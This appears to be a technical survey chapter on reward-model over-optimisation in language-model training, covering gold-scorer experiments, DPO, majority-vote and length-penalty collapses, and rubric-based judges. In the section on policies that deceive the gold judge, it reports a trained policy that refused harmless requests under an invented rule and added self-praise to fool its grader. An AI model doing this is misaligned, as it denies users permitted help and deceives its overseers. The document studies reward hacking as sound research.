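Measuring whether trained reward models make the harmful kind of error requires a stand-in for the true reward. In the most common design, the stand-in is a gold scorer, which labels the data used to train a weaker proxy. Experimenters then optimise a policy against the proxy alone and score its responses at intervals with both the proxy and the gold scorer. As in ordinary practice, the policy is trained without direct feedback from the people whose preferences it should satisfy, but the experiment adds a gold score that ordinary practice lacks. The proxy errs without any planted flaw, because it is weaker than the gold scorer or has seen too few labels, and commercial reward models err for similar reasons.

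### The rise and fall of the gold score

Later experiments followed the design that Gao and colleagues used in 2022. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and the proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-$n$ sampling or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives. To make scores comparable, they shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

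The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Two formulas fit the averages well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gold score, $d$ is the policy's distance from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted separately for each method. $a$ describes how much the gold score initially rises per unit of distance, and $b$ describes how quickly that gain shrinks.

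Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the original mistakenly gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score rather than the distance at which it occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b - b\log d$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and its height is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

For best-of-$n$ with the round numbers $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 0.8 when $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats. Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so 4 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. Choosing from 60,000 responses raises the divergence to 10 nats and lowers the gold score to 0.53. The whole gain would be gone at 16 nats, or about 24 million responses.

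Reinforcement learning responds much more strongly to the quality of the proxy, because $b$ appears in an exponent. With $a$ fixed at 0.6:

| $b$ | Distance $d$ at the peak | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak | KL divergence where the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 0.82 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 4.1 | 16 | 1.01 | 122 |
| 0.20 | 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 | 403 |

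These values are illustrative, but the pattern matches the measurements. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep $a$ constant across all proxy sizes, while $b$ shrank steadily as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For best-of-$n$, both constants changed smoothly with proxy size.

The formula can also be expressed in training steps, because without a KL penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Under the formula, the gain falls to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times the value of $d$ at which it peaks. If the formula holds that far, a run that peaks at step 1,000 would lose all its gain by around step 2,700. The decline is smooth, and the averages show nothing like a spike.

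The best-of-$n$ formula is better supported than the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula from several candidates because it extrapolated best, but it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

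Training the proxy on more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly than adding parameters did. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger policies.

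Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh labels during a run. If a run covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, the sum of the gains is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

In the last row of the table, four rounds would add about 2.0 to the peak score of 1.48. The paper did not test this prediction, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that distances add across rounds. The prediction must fail for large $k$, because it implies unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds.

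### The same curve without a reward model

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without one. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty satisfies $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant $\beta\log Z$ cancels. The policy's own probabilities then serve as the reward model, and training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

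In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two similar methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with those in the dataset. The models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When $\beta$ was small enough to allow large changes, the models often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

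Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-$n$ formula, a quadratic in $d$, fit about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate but don't determine the exact shape of the curve. The experiment also follows the design less strictly, since people supplied the preferences and GPT-4 only checked the results.

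Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, there was no clear relationship between how often a model's implicit reward ranked preference pairs correctly and how good its summaries were, as measured by win rate.

### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues supply a formula for the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues did not. They prove an upper bound on the gain in true reward that grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. To test that form, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Training sets ranged from 600 comparisons from two prompts to 300,000 from a thousand. For each proxy they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$.

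They then fitted a straight line to the peaks of ten 0.6-billion-parameter proxies against each of four functions of $M$. The table shows the share of the variation that each fit explains.

| Peak gold score as a linear function of | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 99.2% |
| $\log M$ | 99.0% |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 80.3% |
| $M$ | 57.1% |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They barely separate the first two rows, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ is almost a straight-line function of $\log M$ for $M$ between 600 and 300,000. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better by a small but statistically significant margin. With noisy labels, a third of which contradicted the gold score, $\log M$ fit slightly better for the smallest proxy.

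Either form means steeply diminishing returns. A 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The test has two limitations. The number of prompts grew along with the number of comparisons, so we can't tell which of the two helped. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training one, which keeps the search close to text that the original model would write.

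### Policies that deceive the gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied the design to language-model judges and much longer runs. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It gave each response a whole-number score from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and compared two kinds:

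- A *non-reasoning judge* outputs the score immediately.
- A *reasoning judge* first writes out its thinking. Most of these learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then had a short phase of reinforcement learning that mainly taught them to produce well-formed output.

Liu and colleagues then used each judge to supply the reward for training three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The policies started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Liu and colleagues tracked the policies' scores on 1,000 held-out prompts.

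Policies exploited the non-reasoning judges at every size. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in their training, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell sharply. With a larger training judge, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, as Gao and colleagues had found for reward models, but they still fell. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall, and rubrics that the gold judge wrote for each prompt did not prevent it either.

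With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The curve looks like that of a policy that has finally learned to do the task well.

The Llama policy had learned to deceive the gold judge. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of its responses and found the same strategy in all of them. The policy declined harmless requests, justified the refusal with an invented rule, and added text claiming that its own answer was good. The gold judge gave these responses high scores. Its instructions already included a warning about responses written to win a high score, and rewriting them several times to counter this particular trick did not help.

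The trick also worked on a different judge with a different task. Liu and colleagues tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's response with that of a fixed baseline model. They also tested a second policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them singly. This policy used a related deception, which misled GPT-4.1 about what the user had asked for. The scores below are win rates adjusted for style.

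| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

Without the style adjustment, the pairwise policy won 99.2% and 97.2% of comparisons. The two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

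A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict any of this. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | falls |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | falls |
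| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | falls |
| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | rises |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | rises |

The gold score rose with one of the two judges whose agreement was about 86 and fell with the other, and the judge with the highest agreement was among those with which it fell. Size and reasoning both helped to some extent, since the gold score still fell with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that imitated the gold judge's reasoning, and broadly fell with an 8-billion-parameter judge that imitated only very brief reasoning. A likely explanation for the rise is that a judge trained to think like the gold judge also picks up its blind spots, so a policy that learns to deceive the copy can deceive the original too. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly, but it fits their finding that an untrained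 Qwen3-4B reasoning judge produced only small gains in the gold score.

### A gold scorer is also a proxy

Gao and colleagues considered their policies too weak to manipulate a grader and warned that their curves might no longer hold for policies that could. The Llama policy that manipulated its grader four years later had 8 billion parameters, not many more than the larger of their two policies.

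The design measures the gap between two scorers, so it detects an exploit only if the exploit does not also raise the gold score. An exploit that raises both scores counts as an improvement. A falling gold score shows that the policy has moved away from the preferences on which the proxy was trained, but when the gold score rises, someone has to read the responses to tell whether they have improved or the policy has found a weakness common to both scorers.

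Gold scorers also make ordinary mistakes. Gao and colleagues show an example in which a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among answers to a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten responses, it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The gold model was right to score the sponge higher. But from 30,000 responses, the proxy picked a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

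Even a gold scorer that reproduced human ratings perfectly would not always measure what people want, because people sometimes prefer a response that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### Majority votes as a reward

Experiments in mathematics avoid the problem because a policy can't exploit an answer key. Researchers can train the policy on a proxy reward and check its answers against a key that isn't used in training.

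He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, ran experiments of this kind with rewards that need no answer key. The main one is a majority vote. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, and each solution earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. The idea is that a model's answers agree more often when they are right.

The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 problems, using the majority vote among its own answers as the reward, and compared it with a run that used the correct answers. At first, the majority-vote run did as well or better on three competition benchmarks. Later, its answers became more consistent but less accurate. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, but nearly every setting led to collapse. When they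 combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Under the formula for the optimal policy, the reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the vote reinforces itself. Suppose 40% of the rollouts give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one. With $\beta = 1$, three rounds of full optimisation would raise the wrong answer's share to 64%, 83% and 93%, and cut the right answer's share to 18%, 8% and 3%. Real updates shift the shares in the same direction, but by less in each round.

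This mechanism alone can't explain the collapse. He and colleagues assume in their proof that each problem keeps the same majority answer throughout training, in which case the majority vote's accuracy would stay constant. In the collapsed runs it fell, in some cases to almost zero, so the majority answers must have changed. The updates from thousands of problems probably add up to a general shift towards answers that are easy to agree on.

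He and colleagues' experiments with small training sets support that reading. The policy did not collapse within 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it did when trained on 512 or more. The results for 32 and for 512 problems each held in all three repetitions. The policy trained on 32 problems moved only 0.057 nats from its starting point, about half as far as the one trained on 512. Performance on the benchmarks improved even when they chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, so the early gains can't come from learning the right answers to the training problems.

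Other rewards based on a model's confidence failed in ways that follow from their formulas:

- One rewarded the total probability of a response. Every additional token multiplies that probability by a number below 1, so the policy wrote shorter and shorter answers.
- Two rewarded low average uncertainty per token. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the policy repeated itself.
- One rewarded token probabilities that were far from uniform. Like the majority vote, it deteriorated more slowly.

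The starting model strongly affected how soon a run collapsed. In a comparison of seven models under settings chosen to speed up collapse, the vote's accuracy fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers.

Training can recover from an exploit. He and colleagues also had models check their own answers in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The self-check became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit it, but its accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct answers rose throughout. The exploit may not have lasted because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A model without instruction training succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts the researchers tried.

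### Length penalties

A reward that checks answers against the correct ones can still ruin a run if it includes another term. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on easy problems, so developers add a term that favours shorter responses. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model for 1,200 steps with several such terms. Their basic reward gave 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. Some versions also made the reward for a wrong answer depend on its length, with a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10.

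The table gives the average number of tokens and the accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The original model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

| Weight on the length of wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
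| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All the runs with a weight above zero collapsed, and the smallest weight did about as much damage as the largest. GRPO's normalisation explains why the size of the weight matters so little. When every rollout in a group is wrong, only length separates their rewards. If rollout $i$ has length $\ell_i$ and reward $-w\,\ell_i$, its advantage is

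$$A_i = \frac{-w\,\ell_i + w\,\mathrm{mean}(\ell)}{w\,\mathrm{std}(\ell)} = -\frac{\ell_i - \mathrm{mean}(\ell)}{\mathrm{std}(\ell)}$$

The weight $w$ cancels, so in such a group a penalty of 0.01 pushes towards shorter answers exactly as hard as a penalty of 0.10. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to argue that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths become similar. A steady push of ordinary size, repeated over hundreds of steps, is enough to shorten the answers.

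The reward formula that Lee and colleagues print for these three versions subtracts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, but their analysis assumes the opposite. If they trained with the printed formula, this mechanism does not explain those collapses. Another of their rewards is unambiguous, because it subtracts up to 0.3 from every answer, right or wrong, in proportion to length. The run with this reward ended at 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens.

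Removing the length term from wrong answers was not enough to prevent collapse, as the second run in the table shows. When every rollout in a group is correct, the same cancellation occurs and the brevity bonus acts at full strength, whatever its nominal size. Lee and colleagues ran this version only twice, on one small model, so how often it collapses is unknown.

These collapses lowered the proxy reward as well as accuracy, so they are not exploits in the usual sense. The original model earned at least 0.888 per problem on MATH-500 from accuracy alone. The second run finished at 59.6% accuracy, so even with the largest bonus on every correct answer it could earn at most 0.596 × 1.3, or 0.77. Within each group, however, normalisation had kept rewarding the shorter answer, and that comparison does not account for the accuracy the policy loses over the following steps.

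## Experiments that check rubric-trained models with stronger judges

Researchers had good reasons to expect rubrics to resist exploitation better than preference-trained reward models do. A preference label records which of two responses won but not why, and Gunjal and colleagues argued that reward models built from such labels overfit to superficial features like length and formatting. A rubric lists what a good response needs, so the judge only has to answer a series of narrow questions, which should help smaller judges most. In one of their tests, judges of various sizes tried to tell an approved medical answer from a copy that the researchers had damaged. Showing the judge a rubric improved its accuracy at every size, and smaller judges gained the most.

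On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, policies trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher than policies trained on a plain mark from 1 to 10. However, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so any exploit of that judge would have raised both scores. Rubric training also raised scores on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7%. Exploitation of the judge can't easily explain that gain, but the test doesn't measure the quality of long written answers.

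A stricter check is to train with the weaker judge and have stronger judges re-score the responses against the same rubrics. Since the prompt, response and rubric are identical, any difference in reward comes from the judges.

### Weak and strong training judges

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the AI data company Scale AI, applied this check to four GRPO runs that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. For both medical and science prompts, they trained one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both domains.

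The panel reward counted a criterion as met only if all three judges accepted it. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end.

A rising training reward can come from better responses, from new mistakes by the judge, or from both. The *exploitation rate* is the share of undeserved credit among the criteria that the policy has just begun to satisfy:

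$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. The set $A_t$ contains the criteria, across all test prompts, that the training judge credits at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The set $B_t$ contains the members of $A_t$ that all three panel judges reject at checkpoint $t$.

Suppose the ear-pain prompt from earlier is the only one in the test set:

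| Criterion (weight) | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel judges accepting it, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the pressure difference (3) | met | met | 3 of 3 |
| Suggests swallowing, yawning or chewing (3) | – | met | 0 of 3 |
| Explains when to see a doctor (2) | – | met | 1 of 3 |
| Mentions that a cold makes it worse (1) | – | – | 0 of 3 |
| Stays under 150 words (1) | – | met | 3 of 3 |

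The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 6. The panel unanimously rejects only the one about swallowing, which has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 50%. Requiring unanimity makes the measure conservative, since a majority rule would also reject the criterion about seeing a doctor and raise the rate to 83%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, these earned higher panel rewards, but the rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

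The rate can rise even if the judge isn't making more mistakes. The policy's answer to a prompt changes between checkpoints, so some criteria gain credit by chance, and some of that credit is mistaken. Once genuine improvement stops, chance credits make up a larger share of new credits, and the rate rises. The plateau in panel reward confirms that improvement stopped, but the rate alone can't show how much of its rise came from newly learned exploits.

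HealthBench provided an outside check on the two medical runs, with GPT-4.1 grading 1,000 conversations. The run trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter, but it is 19% by their own scores). The run trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

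### How judges give undeserved credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each case, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three families of similar size. The examples below are invented to fit the ear-pain prompt.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Response that wrongly earns credit |
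|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Suggests swallowing and warns against flying with an ear infection | Only suggests swallowing |
| Treating implicit content as explicit | 34.6% | Explains why yawning helps | Recommends yawning without a reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | States that pressure in the middle ear lags behind cabin pressure | Mentions that flying can hurt the ears |

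The most common error, at 32.9%, was accepting a two-part criterion when only one part was met. The grading instructions already required the judge to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so a clearer warning may not be enough.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that such errors reflect general limits of rubric grading rather than the weaknesses of one model. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 wrote every diagnosis and was told to leave out the subject matter, which could have made the mixes look more alike than they were.

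Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested directly whether credit depends on the content a criterion requires. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that could satisfy it, while keeping the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. GPT-4o-mini's rate was therefore only 11 percentage points lower when the required content was removed than when the generic statements were. Some of the original credit may have been undeserved, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the deletion.

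In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

### Correctly applied rubrics can reward worse answers

A perfect judge would remove these errors, but the rubric could still be a poor description of quality. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its final responses with those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. When the panel judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The rubric-free judges also rated five aspects of quality and gave an overall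 mark, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Aspect | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training with the strong judge reduced this damage but did not prevent it. In medicine, the policy trained with the weak judge lost more than twice as much overall quality as the one trained with the strong judge. In science, overall quality fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

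The likely cause is that the rubrics mainly reward including things. A *presence-based criterion* gives credit for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while an *absence-based criterion* gives credit for avoiding something, such as a false statement. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

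This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts that an answer should contain but not all the ways it could mislead. A general rule against errors is also weak in a yes-or-no rubric. If one criterion is "contains no incorrect statements", the first error loses all the points for that criterion and later errors lose no more, while each added fact can still earn credit. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria from model-written rubrics left the policy's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that models are poor at anticipating which failures matter.

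Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation is correlational. They compared responses to the same prompt across checkpoints and found that those satisfying more presence-based criteria tended to be longer ($r = 0.53$) and to contain more incorrect claims ($r = 0.20$), but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims ($r = -0.01$). This suggests that the responses contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims.

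The size of the preference for the untrained model also depends on the judges' instructions. The rubric-free judges scored factual correctness by counting false claims, which penalises a long answer even if its error rate is normal. Their prompt also told them to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it disadvantages the kind of response that rubric training produced. By contrast, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that rubric training also raised scores from two judges that saw a reference answer but no rubric. Those judges weighed correctness, completeness and relevance, and their instructions did not mention conciseness.

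Rubrics don't normally change a judge's preferences as much as they did in the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, where rubric-based and rubric-free majorities agreed on only 27.8% of the prompts where both had a clear winner. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that rankings of medical answers with and without a rubric agreed on the better response in 91.5% of pairs. One study used five general criteria and the other used a list written for each prompt. Even so, the difference in agreement fits the idea that a rubric can rank ordinary answers well and fail on answers optimised to satisfy it.

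HealthBench scores can hide the same problem, because presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. The medical policy trained with the strong judge improved steadily on HealthBench, yet rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link this smaller majority to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but neither the training nor the rubric-free judges used those rubrics. A simpler explanation is that answer length increased less on these prompts, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

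### The self-internalization gap

Running a panel of frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. Their *self-internalization gap* compares how likely the policy finds a good answer with and without the rubric in front of it:

1. Put the rubric $C_i$ into the policy's instructions and sample ten responses $o_{i,j}$ to each of 300 prompts $x_i$.
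2. Compute each response's average log-probability per token, $\ell$, with the rubric in the instructions.
3. Remove the rubric and compute the same average for the same response.
4. Subtract the first average from the second, and take the mean over all responses:

$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{mean}_{i,j}\big[\ell(o_{i,j}\mid x_i) - \ell(o_{i,j}\mid x_i, C_i)\big]$$

Suppose the typical token of such a response has a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.50 without it. The gap $\Delta_t$ is then $\log 0.50 - \log 0.60$, or about −0.18. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.55, the gap narrows to about −0.09, because the policy has become more likely to write rubric-satisfying answers without seeing the rubric. $-\Delta_t$ estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

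The method works only if the policy writes good answers when it can see the rubric. Even the untrained model earned a panel reward of 0.75 in medicine with the rubric in view, about twice the highest reward training achieved without it. Rewards with the rubric in view stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak-judge medical run, so the target did not deteriorate.

Within each of the four runs, the gap and the panel reward had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both improve early in a run will correlate well anyway, so the timing of their peaks is a stricter test. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel reward in every run. In the runs with weak judges, the gap then stalled or reversed, while the training judge's reward gave no indication that training should stop.

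A developer could therefore keep the checkpoint where the gap is closest to zero. In the weak-judge medical runs at three model sizes, the panel reward of this checkpoint was at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint. Choosing by training reward gave a panel reward between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best. Both differences are small because the panel reward levelled off in these runs and never crashed, so the method's value is unproven in runs where training does more damage.

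The gap also can't be used to detect a bad rubric. With the strong judge, it kept closing until the end of training, even though rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model. The gap measures how far the policy has learned to meet the rubric's criteria, whether or not that improves the answer.

### Rubric Dropout

Shan and Shao describe exploiting a rubric as a form of overfitting to one fixed list of criteria. Changing the list at every step is a remedy that follows from this view, and Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Rubric Dropout*.

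To get a baseline for over-optimisation, the researchers first trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical or science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used new rubrics to grade the model's answers to new prompts. Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it was affordable for these checks but not for training.

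On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, the two scores rose together at first. Around step 240, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% and began to decline, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. Sonnet's score fell much more steeply on ResearchQA, a set of research questions from many fields, from 67.5% near step 200 to 46% at step 600. By then the science policy's answers all ran to the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. This run ended in collapse as well as over-optimisation, and GPT-4o-mini was still rewarding the degenerate text.

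Rubric Dropout removes a random fraction $f$ of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde r(x,y;m) = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

The mask $m_k$ is 1 if the method keeps criterion $k$ and 0 if it drops it. The judge still scores every criterion in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging.

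All rollouts for a prompt share one mask because GRPO compares them with one another. In the ear-pain example, rollout B met the criteria on pressure (weight 3), swallowing (3) and colds (1). Its reward is 1 if the mask keeps exactly those three, but 3 out of 6, or 0.5, if the mask keeps pressure, seeing a doctor and the word limit. With separate masks, two identical responses could therefore get different rewards, and the update would reinforce one and discourage the other. A shared mask also gives every rollout the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO computes the advantage.

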